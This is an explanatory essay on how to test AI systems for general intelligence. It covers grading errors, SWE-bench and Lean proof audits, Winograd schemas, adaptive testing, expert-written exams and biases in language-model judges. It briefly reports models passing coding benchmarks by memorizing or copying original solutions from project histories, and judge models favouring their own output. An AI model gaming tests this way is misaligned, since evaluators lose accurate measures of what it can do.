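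Shieber notes that real interrogators don't sample independently, because they base new questions on earlier answers. Adapting questions this way can in theory make errors much rarer than the bound suggests, but it helps only if the interrogator is good at finding weaknesses. That skill requires some of the understanding that the sampling argument seemed to make unnecessary.

The bound also assumes that the tester grades every answer correctly. Suppose a system is right on half of all questions, and the grader accepts every right answer but also half of the wrong ones. The system's average score will be 50 + 25 = 75 per cent, exactly at the pass mark, so it will pass about half the time. Asking a thousand more questions won't help, because more questions reduce the role of luck but not the grader's error rate. Grading mistakes are more likely in a conversation, where the grader has to decide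 whether a reply makes sense, than in the graph test, where grading meant comparing two numbers.

### Unit tests and human reviewers

Software is a good place to see how well automatic grading works, because much of the grading there is already done with unit tests and human reviewers can examine the same code. In a small comparison described in *Research Update* (2025), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed between 20 minutes and four hours for each task, or 1.3 hours on average. The model worked without help and couldn't see the tests its code had to pass.

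It passed all the tests in 38 per cent of its attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. METR's staff then read 15 of its submissions and found that the projects could not accept any of them as they were.

The tests measured basic function fairly well. The reviewers found faults in core functionality in all 11 submissions that failed the tests and in only one of the four that passed, so the two methods agreed in 14 of 15 cases. But none of the four passing submissions included adequate tests of its own, three had poor documentation, and three had problems with formatting or similar conventions. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to make a passing submission acceptable. That is about a third of the time the original work took, so the model's code was still useful.

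Four passing submissions are very few, and the reviewers neither maintained the projects nor judged the code blind. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) describes a much better study. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems that users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. A system receives a description of the problem and the code from before the problem was fixed, then submits a proposed change, called a patch. The patch passes if it satisfies the tests for the fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

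METR recruited four active maintainers from three of these projects to review 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 problems. It didn't tell them where any patch came from. To find out how strict the maintainers were, it also showed them 47 patches by human developers that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of these, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68 per cent. A model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would therefore get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

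Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' scores averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's. METR concludes that the maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some rejections were about style or the project's conventions, which a general test of intelligence could perhaps ignore. But other patches were rejected because they broke other code or didn't solve the reported problem, which are errors the tests are meant to catch.

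The models may be capable of better work than the study measured. They had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their patches after comments from reviewers, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better. The human verdicts are also an unreliable standard, since the maintainers rejected almost a third of the patches that their own projects had once accepted.

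### Tests that reject correct answers

An automatic checker can also be too strict. METR checked for this by showing maintainers 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a patch that deserved to pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a much worse result. OpenAI examined 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts each. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in the tests or the description of 82 problems, which is 59.4 per cent of those examined and about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark.

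In 35.5 per cent of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One problem concerned a tool that draws diagrams of computer code. Its tests imported a function called get_annotation, a name that the problem description never mentioned, so a programmer who repaired the tool perfectly but chose another name would fail. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for work that the problem description didn't include. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked whether two others had been repaired.

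The findings of METR and OpenAI conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI asked whether a problem's tests could reject a correct solution, while METR asked whether particular rejected patches were good. A patch that fails an unfair test may still be a poor patch. OpenAI also selected the problems that a strong model kept failing, where unfair tests were most likely to be found.

Unfair tests distort results more when a model has already seen the answers in training. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its engineers considered almost impossible. For one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. All the frontier models that OpenAI probed could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description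 for at least some problems. The tests can therefore fail a good programmer who is new to the project and pass a model that has memorized the names the original developer chose.

Expert reviewers had missed these faults. When OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems, and only 500 made it into the benchmark. After the 2026 audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdraws that recommendation and estimates that about 30 per cent of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are broken. The forum post *SWE-bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit of the whole set, which estimated that 15 to 24 per cent of the tasks were unsolvable.

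Some of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro are too easy to pass. In 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the fault human reviewers chose most often was tests that let incomplete repairs through. The best models' scores, which rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months, also suggest that some broken tasks can be passed. If only 70 per cent of the tasks are sound, a model that scores 80.3 per cent must have passed broken tasks amounting to about a tenth of the set. Models may have benefited from lax tests, guessed an unstated requirement or known the answer already. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

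It is hard to correct one kind of error without causing the other. Stricter tests catch more incomplete repairs, but they are more likely to reject good solutions their author didn't foresee. To avoid both errors, the author has to anticipate every good and bad solution, whereas a human reviewer only has to understand the one submitted.

### Proofs that a program can check

Proof checkers avoid most of these difficulties. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in formal notation, and a program checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof can take any approach, including one that nobody expected, and checking it doesn't require understanding why it works.

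Proofs in ordinary language still need human graders. When an experimental OpenAI model attempted the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, three former medallists graded its proofs, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer*. A month earlier, the mathematician Terence Tao had said of the many long proofs a model would produce during training, "You can't hire enough humans to grade those". Research mathematics is even harder to grade. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), which covers ten problems from specialised fields, says that correctness there "is hard to establish without expert review".

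In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, far more than experts could review quickly. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they fall into 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with roughly 4,000 problems. OpenAI released Lean versions of many proofs but acknowledged that some results without a Lean version could contain errors.

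According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42 per cent of the main results have a formal version. The day after the release, OpenAI removed three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others. A proof checker catches this kind of error, which a tired reader can miss. Mathematicians have to check the other 58 per cent of the main results themselves. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts typically need months or even years to review a major result.

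Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person also has to check that the statement means what the mathematician intended. Suppose the intended theorem is that there are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by two. A careless author might formalise it as "for every number n, there are primes p and q greater than n that differ by at most two". This is far easier to prove, because p and q can be the same prime and Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes. Lean would accept a correct proof of this statement, even though it isn't the intended theorem.

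Checking the statements is still much less work than checking the proofs. According to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a company blog post about an earlier release, a reader has to compare twelve formal statements with the intended theorems instead of checking 249 pages. This helps the weak judge, though she still has to know enough mathematics to understand the twelve statements.

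Even when a system correctly proves the right theorem, a tester needs to know how it produced the proof before drawing a conclusion about its ability, and a proof checker can't confirm that. Techno-Science points out that a formal check can't establish whether a result is new or important. It also can't show how much help the system had. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland says that people should treat such claims as unverified until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results.

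### How much of general ability the checks reach

Nobody has measured what share of general ability automatic checks can cover, and there is no agreed list of abilities to calculate it from. Software and mathematics, which are among the easiest fields to check by program, provide a rough guide. Even there, the tests in METR's larger study passed about twice as many AI patches as the maintainers would have merged, and fewer than half of the main results in OpenAI's release have a formal proof. In translation, comedy or legal advice, a program can check only fragments. For example, it might confirm that the court cases in a legal memo exist, but not assess whether the advice is sound. Checks by fixed rule therefore probably cover only a minority of what people mean by general intelligence, although they can be excellent where they apply.

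This share can grow, since OpenAI plans to add more formal proofs and testers can sometimes find an objective outcome to wait for, as in the cancer example. But after its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI pointed to GDPVal, a test for which experts write the tasks privately and trained reviewers grade each solution as a whole. It called this approach resource-intensive but increasingly necessary.

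Scores on checkable questions are also a poor guide to performance on other questions. Developers now train models with automatic scoring as the reward, so METR expects the models to be better at tasks that a program can grade than at tasks that it can't. If so, the checkable questions are a biased sample of all questions, and Shieber's bound doesn't apply to the others, no matter how many unit tests and proof checks a system passes. METR's evidence for this is still limited. In its 2025 study, the model also made decent though incomplete progress on things the tests didn't cover, such as documentation, so ability on such work may be improving at a similar pace from a lower starting point.

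## Who chooses the questions

Even a perfect grader can only mark answers to questions that someone chose to ask. In most benchmarks, people write the questions months or years before the test and every system gets the same ones, whereas Turing's interrogator made them up during the conversation.

### What a fixed list measures

Suppose a test has 100 questions. System A has seen none of them and can solve 60 per cent of new questions of this kind, so it scores about 60. System B can solve only 30 per cent of new questions, but its training data contained the answers to 50 of the 100. It gets those 50 right and about 15 of the rest, so it scores about 65. The weaker system scores higher, and a reader who sees only the two totals cannot tell why.

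Developers can get a similar result without any leaked answers if they train a system on thousands of similar questions. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, calls this buying skill. He argues that unlimited training data or unlimited built-in knowledge can produce any level of skill at a task, and that the score then doesn't show how well the system would handle anything else. He uses chess to explain why people misread such scores. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it, but a chess program may owe its skill to the intelligence of its programmers.

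Chollet therefore wants a test of general intelligence to use tasks that neither the system nor its developers know in advance. Developers who know the tasks can prepare a system for them without showing it any test questions. He quotes a paraphrase of the computer scientist John McCarthy that defines AI as making machines do tasks "they have never seen and have not been prepared for beforehand".

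Chollet points out that a fixed list lets anyone repeat the test cheaply and gives every system the same questions. A judge who is free to choose the questions can easily ask something new, but two systems will then get different questions, which may explain the gap between their scores. A secret list is a compromise, because it is the same for every system and new to the developers, at least until it leaks.

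### The Winograd Schema Challenge

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed replacing Turing's interrogator with multiple-choice questions that a program could mark. Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022), some of whom helped to create the test, describe its history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, and the difference changes what a pronoun refers to. The best-known example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "small" replaces "large", "it" refers to the suitcase. The system sees one sentence of the pair, chosen at random, and has to say what the pronoun refers to. Guessing gives 50 per cent, and people score around 95.

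The pairs prevent some simple tricks from working. A program that always picks the nearest noun will get one sentence in each pair right and the other wrong, so it will average 50 per cent. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by word association. For example, he would exclude a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" was going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

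The Winograd Schema Challenge automated the grading but left the choice of questions to a few patient experts. Ernest Davis wrote most of the online collection in the summer of 2010, working an hour a day and producing three schemas in that time. Many promising ideas failed. In one, Tom's books are full of mistakes, and some of "them" are either foolish or worthless. Davis and his colleagues dropped it because "foolish" goes with "mistake" much more often than with "book". The standard collection stopped at 285 sentences, and nobody has found a way to produce good schemas in large numbers. Kocijan and colleagues add that it is often hard to tell whether a schema meets the rules at all.

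In February 2011 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter warned Davis that the prize would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" with no understanding behind them. No such techniques appeared for years. Six systems entered the only competition, in 2016, and the best got 58 per cent on a preliminary set of 60 pronoun problems. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) dates the first better-than-chance result on the original collection, 57.1 per cent, to 2018. Researchers then took language models already trained on huge amounts of text and trained them further on problems of the same type. Accuracy reached 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November.

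Critics had found flaws in the questions before scores rose this far. Kocijan and colleagues report that in 2018 one group identified 37 sentences, out of the 273 that most researchers used, that a program could solve by word association. In one, a tree crashes through a roof, and the owner has to get "it" either repaired or removed. But a system that got all 37 right and guessed the rest would score only about 57 per cent, so these sentences explain little of the rise to 90. In 2021 another group also blamed lax scoring and knowledge leaked from the training data. When they corrected for these problems, the models did much worse.

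Davis and his co-authors accept that the challenge failed. It was easy for people and easy to score, as they had hoped, but it did not adequately test common sense. They had assumed that because people use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, a machine would have to as well. Their criticism of the test doesn't depend on their low opinion of language models, which dates from 2022, before models became far better at everyday reasoning. They now doubt that any large set of small questions of one kind can test common sense. They suggest free-form questions with free-form answers, or an interactive examination. Either would bring back much of the work that Levesque wanted to automate.

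They had considered making systems explain their choices but had no clear way to grade the explanations. *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* describes a similar trade-off. Having a system pick the right explanation from a list makes the questions even harder to write, and having it supply its own makes the answers harder to grade.

### Questions from a formula

A program can write questions faster than Davis could if the questions follow a formal rule, like the letter series of the C-Test. It can also use the complexity of the rule to estimate how hard a series will be before anyone attempts it. "Write each letter twice" is a shorter rule than "write the first letter once, the second twice, the third three times". A longer rule generally makes a harder series, and the program can keep lengthening the rule.

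A formal measure of difficulty doesn't depend on people. School examiners usually find out how hard a question is by trying it on pupils, but that method fails for questions that no person can solve. The formal measure still works for such questions, so the test could in principle rank systems that are all better than any human.

In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe extended the idea to an "anytime universal test", meant to suit any kind of system at any level of ability. The tester picks each problem based on how the system did on earlier ones, and can stop at any time with an estimate, though a longer test gives a more accurate one. Hernández-Orallo concedes that few people have used such tests. One likely reason is that a high score on abstract patterns is weak evidence that a system can draft a contract or calm an angry customer.

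### The next question

The anytime test borrows from adaptive testing, which examiners of people have used for decades. A question that is almost certain to be solved tells the tester very little, and so does one that is almost certain to be failed. If p is the chance that the system solves a question, the most that a right-or-wrong result can tell the tester, in bits, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

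The result of a pass-or-fail question gives an average of 1 bit of information when the system has a 50% chance of solving it, but only 0.29 bits when the chance is 95%. The tester should therefore choose questions that the system has about an even chance of solving.

Suppose the questions come in 15 levels of difficulty, and a system solves everything up to some level and nothing above it. Before the test, the tester considers all 16 outcomes, from level 0 to level 15, equally likely.

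1. The tester asks a question from level 8, which the system has an even chance of solving. It succeeds, so its level is between 8 and 15.
2. A question from level 12 splits the remaining possibilities in half. The system fails, which leaves 8 to 11.
3. The system solves a question from level 10, which leaves 10 and 11.
4. It fails a question from level 11, so its level is 10.

Four questions have given the same result as all fifteen would have. Real adaptive tests work on the same principle, but they estimate probabilities and use more questions because systems sometimes miss easy questions or guess hard ones correctly.

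The method depends on a single scale of difficulty that suits the system being tested. In the example, the tester never asked anything below level 8, because a system that solves level 8 is assumed to solve level 3 as well. That assumption is usually safe for schoolchildren, but an AI system might pass level 10 and fail level 3, and the adaptive test would miss the failure. Hernández-Orallo counts such surprises among the most informative results, but to find them a tester has to spend time on questions that are nearly pointless according to the scale.

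### A tester that learns

In Hernández-Orallo's proposal for adversarial testing, the tester is a program that learns during the test. The proposal was inspired by generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces, for example, pictures of birds and a second tries to tell them from real photographs. Each improves by competing with the other. In adversarial testing, the system and the tester also compete, but the system tries to score well instead of imitating something. The tester looks for the questions that reveal most about the system's ability, and can use what it learns about one system when it tests the next.

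The tester has to be rewarded for questions whose results are informative, so it also needs some measure of difficulty. If it were rewarded for every failure, it would learn to generate questions so hard that every system fails them. It should instead move towards borderline cases, where a system that has grasped a concept and one that has learned a shortcut would give different answers.

He argues for machine testers partly on the grounds that people are running out of hard questions. Few people could now devise a chess position that defeats the best programs, and he expects the same to happen in other fields. Researchers have coped by replacing each benchmark once systems match human performance on it, but someone has to think up every replacement. Training improves human judges only up to a point, because their mental resources and motivation are limited, and he thinks machines could go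 further.

The case for automation is strongest for chess, mazes and letter series, where a program can generate a problem and compute the answer. It is weaker for common sense, because the tester needs part of the ability it is testing. Suppose a program has the template "If I turn a bowl of ___ upside down, will it fall out?" and a list of foods. It can produce a question about soup and another about frozen soup, but marking the answers requires knowing that frozen soup may stick to the bowl. Choosing a revealing question also requires knowing that frozen soup is a more interesting case than tomato soup. Hernández-Orallo accepts that it is hard to build a tester that understands everyday physics and psychology, though he doesn't think it impossible.

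Researchers have found partial ways around this. The SWAG benchmark takes the true caption for the next event in a video and has a program write three false ones. The video supplies the right answer, so the program doesn't have to know it, but people still check that the false captions would not fool a human. In a 2020 experiment, the tester reworded questions into logically equivalent forms. This required only logic, because a system that understands a question should answer every form the same way. The language models of the time did no better than guessing.

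A current language model could write the question about frozen soup and a hundred like it. People might then only have to check the questions, which is less work than writing them. But a model may fail to ask about the things it misunderstands, and a system trained on similar data may misunderstand the same things. People checking the model's questions would not see what it had left out. In 2020 Hernández-Orallo wrote that adversarial testing had made little progress since his first proposals a decade earlier, and the questions in the best-known recent tests still come from people.

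### Experts write and models filter

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI released the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in early 2025. They made it because existing benchmarks were close to saturation, the point at which top systems score so high that a test no longer separates them. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) describes a collaboration of nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries. Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

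Models did the first round of filtering. According to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam*, contributors made over 70,000 attempts to write a question, and about 13,000 produced one that stumped the leading models. Expert reviewers then cut the number to 2,500. The organisers explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that they chose questions with short, definite answers so that a machine could grade them.

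This filter affects what a score means. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) reports that GPT-4o got only 2.7 per cent on the first release. But the organisers had thrown out every question that the leading models could answer, so those models were bound to start near zero. The low scores did not show that they would fail 97 per cent of graduate-level questions. Scores later rose, with Google's Gemini 3 reaching 48.4 per cent. The exam is useful for comparing systems as they improve, but it can't show how well any of them would do on expert questions in general. Shieber's sampling bound couldn't show this either, because it assumes that the tester draws questions at random.

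The filter also favours questions with wrong answers. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50 of them. If the models correctly answer 80 per cent of the other 950, the filter discards 760 and keeps 190. On the 50 faulty questions, the filter marks a model wrong when it gives the right answer. It discards a faulty question only if a model makes the same mistake as the contributor, so nearly all 50 survive. Faulty questions therefore rise from 5 per cent of the submissions to about 21 per cent of the roughly 240 that remain.

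Reviewers were supposed to catch these but had little time. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of Humanity's Last Exam questions are wrong or misleading* describes an audit by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science. Using human reviewers and AI analysis, FutureHouse concluded that about 29 per cent of the biology and chemistry questions had answers that the published literature contradicted or showed to be misleading. The figure doesn't cover the other subjects. AI World links the errors to the filter and to a rule that reviewers should spend no more than five minutes checking the reasoning behind an answer. FutureHouse also complained about trivia, such as a question about which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in a particular year. Failing such a question doesn't reveal much about a model's intelligence.

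FutureHouse then released a smaller set of biology and chemistry questions that both its AI tool and human experts had checked. Scale AI kept some questions private to find out whether developers were tuning their models to the public ones. It also said that a high score would not by itself suggest artificial general intelligence.

### Simple questions that models miss

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released a test with the opposite aim. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) looked for questions that most people can answer easily but leading models still sometimes get wrong. They collected embarrassing model failures that people had posted on social media, sorted them by the skill involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Reviewers also had to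 agree that the task was easy to explain, that people could solve it without special knowledge, and that a failure would seem absurd.

This produced 321 questions, from which the team built a final set of 544, grouped into 136 families of four closely related versions. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of the questions correctly on a single attempt. When they had to be right across repeated attempts and all four versions, their average fell to 85.8 per cent. Misread pictures accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers.

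An adaptive test could miss these failures, since a model that can do graduate-level mathematics would never get a question about coloured letters. People noticed them by using the models for ordinary tasks. A program could have run the five models and counted the errors, but the reviewers' criteria depend on what people find easy and what surprises them, which a machine could only learn from people. The error rates should be read with the same caution as those of Humanity's Last Exam, because the team started with questions that some model had failed. A model that gets 3 per cent of them wrong may get a smaller share of everyday questions wrong.

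In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google acknowledges that models had improved significantly on the test over the previous six months. To keep it up to date, Google invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still miss, through a three-week contest on Kaggle, its site for machine-learning competitions. The winners share $50,000 worth of Kaggle merchandise, according to Rojas (2026) in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

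Google DeepMind keeps 432 of the 544 questions secret. Developers can't train a model on these, but they can read the list of skills and practise on the 112 public examples. This falls short of Chollet's requirement because the developers already know what kinds of question the test contains.

### An undisclosed job

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, wants to go back to free questioning. Ng (2026) writes in *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* that almost every current benchmark has a test set fixed in advance, so developers tune their models to it, at least indirectly. He adds that any fixed set measures only a narrow part of intelligence.

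In Ng's "Turing-AGI Test", a human judge designs several days of work and doesn't reveal it beforehand. The system gets a computer with internet access, a web browser and video-call software, as a remote employee would. The judge might train it as a call-centre operator, then have it take calls and give it feedback. It passes if it does the job as well as a skilled human. Ng prefers this to Turing's game because contestants in the Loebner Prize, a competition based on that game, could fool judges by imitating typing errors. He also thinks most people understand general intelligence in a machine as the ability to do such work.

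The test comes closer to Chollet's requirement than either exam, and it can measure whether a system learns on the job. But one call-centre job tests only a small part of intelligence. Because the judge can choose any job, it is risky for a developer to prepare for only a few, but a system might still be lucky with the one it gets. A fair test would need a varied set of jobs, and Ng doesn't specify how many. Each job takes days to run and needs a judge who knows the work well enough to design the test.

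Comparing systems is also difficult. If two developers bring their systems to the judge a month apart, the second developer may have heard about the call centre. The judge could set a different job, but that job might be easier. Testing both systems in the same week would solve this, though the judge would need new jobs for the next contest.

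## Language models as judges

Ng's test requires someone to grade several days of work, and skilled graders are expensive. *Metric Match* (2026) reports that an expert oncologist can charge up to $500 an hour. An automatic checker costs almost nothing but can't grade most open-ended work. A model judge can attempt to grade such work for far less than an oncologist charges. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes how developers came to use model judges to compare systems, filter training data and supply the reward during training.

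### From prompt to verdict

The name LLM-as-a-judge comes from Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023), who tested chat models as graders in *Judging LLM-as-a-judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. *Agent-as-a-Judge* writes the procedure as

ŷ = J(x, C)

where x is the answer to be graded, C is everything else that the tester puts in front of the judge, and ŷ is the verdict. At a minimum, C contains the question and an instruction, such as "Rate this joke from 1 to 10 for how funny it is." The model replies in ordinary text, and a short program picks out the number.

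The tester has to tell the judge what "funny" or "helpful" means. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) explains that the tester defines such terms in the prompt and relies on what the model learned in training for the rest. Many testers also write a rubric, which breaks a vague standard into smaller ones. A rubric for a letter to a tenant might give two points for the correct notice period, one for naming the right property, and one for a civil tone. The judge then makes several easier decisions, but someone has to know which points matter in such a letter.

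A judge can also compare two answers instead of rating each one separately. It might give two jokes a 6 each, but it has to choose between them if the prompt asks which is funnier. Comparisons are better at separating answers of similar quality, but covering every pair requires more judgments. With 20 systems, a tester needs 190 comparisons per question instead of 20 ratings.

When model judges compare two answers, they tend to favour one because of its position, whether first or second. The standard precaution is to run each comparison twice, with the order swapped. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, add that the judge should ideally not come from the same model family as the system it grades, because models tend to prefer their own output. Researchers have also found that judges favour long answers.

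A reference answer makes judging much easier. If the prompt contains the correct dose of a drug, the judge only has to check whether the system's answer gives the same dose, perhaps in other words or units, rather than supply the correct dose itself.

Before relying on a judge, a tester should calibrate it against people. Suppose people have sorted a few hundred answers into good and bad, and the judge passes 90 per cent of the good ones and 30 per cent of the bad ones. It then passes 66 per cent of a new system's answers. If b is the share that are really good,

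0.9b + 0.3(1 − b) = 0.66

and b = 0.6, so the raw score was six points too high. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds these two pass rates into a more elaborate estimate, and says that most testing pipelines either treat the judge's output as the truth or apply rough corrections. The simple correction also has a weak spot. If the new system writes more persuasive bad answers than the old ones did, and the judge passes 50 per cent of them, then b is only 0.4. A tester would have to collect new human verdicts to find this out.

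### Agreement with people

Testers usually report a judge's inter-rater agreement with people, meaning how often both give the same verdict. On MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues' set of open-ended questions, model judges agreed with experts 85 per cent of the time, according to *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025) cites JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of tests in which agreement with human annotators varied widely by task and model.

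These figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often two people agree. *GDPval* (2025) describes OpenAI's test of professional work, which covers 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy. Experts compare two pieces of work for the same task and choose the better one. OpenAI also offers an experimental automated grader for 220 of the tasks. Empirical Economics of AI, an online catalogue of research, reports that the grader agrees with the experts 66 per cent of the time, while experts agree with one another 71 per cent of the time.

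If ties are left aside, a coin toss would agree with an expert about half the time, so the experts beat chance by only 21 points and the grader by 16, which makes the five-point gap larger than it looks. The grader also has a bias that matters for comparing companies. *Automated Grader Agreement Ceiling*, a page of notes on the test, reports that the grader is based on GPT-5 and agrees less with the experts when it assesses work by OpenAI's more capable models. Agreement among experts, and between the grader and experts, was highest for weak models, whose work is easy to tell from a professional's. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reports that OpenAI's researchers do not consider the grader "a full substitute" for expert graders.

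GDPval weakens the case for keeping people as graders, since replacing a second expert with the automated grader would reduce consistency only slightly. It doesn't show whether a judge can assess an ability it lacks, because the grader used GPT-5, which was one of the strongest models of its time and could attempt the same professional tasks.

Human verdicts are an imperfect standard. *EuroExec* (2026), a benchmark of decisions that European executives face, concludes that human evaluation is the best way to assess open-ended work, but concedes that another panel would produce different numbers. The organisers also lose access to their experts over time, which makes it hard to add new models. They tried only one AI judge, and it showed the biases that earlier researchers had described. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that an AI judge's correlation with human graders can look artificially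 high when the humans are unsure, for instance because nobody explained a subjective grading task properly.

A judge's scores can contain large errors even when its agreement with excellent experts is high. Suppose two systems each give 100 answers, and the judge agrees with the experts on 85 from each. System A gives 60 good answers, and the judge passes all of them plus 15 bad ones, so A scores 75. System B gives 75 good answers, but the judge fails 15 of them, so B scores 60. The judge therefore ranks A above B, although B gave more good answers.

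Dorner and colleagues prove that if a judge's agreement rate is a, its scores can be too high or too low by as much as 1 − a. Without further assumptions, it can therefore reliably rank only systems whose true scores differ by more than 2(1 − a). At 85 per cent agreement, that is 30 percentage points. The best models often differ by two or three points, and ranking models two points apart would require agreement above 99 per cent. This is a worst case. A real judge's errors may be similar for all systems and largely cancel out in a ranking, but the agreement rate alone can't show whether they do.

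### Judges that know less than the system

A judge is especially likely to make errors that depend on the system being tested when that system is better than the judge. Suppose the tester uses the judge's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions as the key, and the judge gets 80 right. System A gets the same 80 right and 5 more, so its true score is 85. System B gets the same 80 right and 15 more, so its true score is 95.

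If a system and the judge both get a yes-or-no question wrong, they must have given the same answer. System A therefore agrees with the judge on the 80 questions they both get right and the 15 they both get wrong, and scores 95. System B agrees with the judge on 80 questions they both get right and 5 they both get wrong, and scores 85. A system loses a point each time it correctly answers a question the judge gets wrong.

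Dorner and colleagues prove that this reversal is complete whenever every system correctly answers all the questions that the judge does. They cite earlier research suggesting that better classifiers mostly get right what worse ones get right. In a more realistic trial, they used Llama 3 70B to supply the answer key for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The judge was right on 79 per cent of the questions, yet it badly scrambled the ranking of the ten best models.

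This strongly supports the claim that a judge that grades by answering the question itself needs the ability it tests. This reasoning doesn't apply to problems like factoring, where checking an answer is easier than finding one.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick et al., 2025) tested how well model judges grade answers to questions they can't answer correctly themselves. The judges agreed with human experts much less on those questions than on the ones they could answer. A correct reference answer written by a person helped a great deal, and a weaker judge with a good reference could do better than a stronger judge with a reference written by a model. The drop in agreement without references supports the claim that grading a question requires being able to answer it. The improvement with references suggests that the judge itself may not need that ability, but the test as a whole still does, because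 somebody who could answer the question had to write the reference.

A judge may also share the system's mistakes. For example, a judge that wrongly predicts that frozen soup always falls out of an upturned bowl will mark that answer correct and mark down a system that gives the right one. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' errors are and found that judges give higher scores to models whose errors resemble their own. Models were already known to favour their own output, but this finding means that choosing a judge from another company may not be enough to avoid bias. It supports the weak form of the argument, that a judge can't detect flaws it doesn't recognise as flaws. It also gives testers a reason to have people do some of the grading, since people are less likely to make the same mistakes as a model.

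### How many human labels a judge can save

A tester can keep using a cheap language model as the judge and correct its results with a few human grades. Suppose the judge passes 80 per cent of 100,000 answers. Experts grade another 1,000 answers and pass 70 per cent of them, while the judge passes 78 per cent of the same 1,000. The judge's pass rate seems to be eight points too high, so the corrected estimate is 72 per cent. Statisticians call this method prediction-powered inference. Its estimates are correct on average, however biased the judge is, because the experts' sample measures the judge's bias on the system being tested.

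The correction is itself uncertain, since it rests on 1,000 answers. To reduce the uncertainty, the tester needs either more expert labels or a judge whose verdicts follow the experts' more closely. Dorner and colleagues worked out how far a better judge can help. Let s be the true verdict on an answer (1 for good, 0 for bad), s̃ the judge's verdict, r the correlation between them, and n the number of expert labels. With experts alone, the variance of the estimated score is

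Var(s) / n

If the tester adds a practically unlimited number of judge verdicts and weights them in the best way, the variance falls to

(1 − r²) · Var(s) / n

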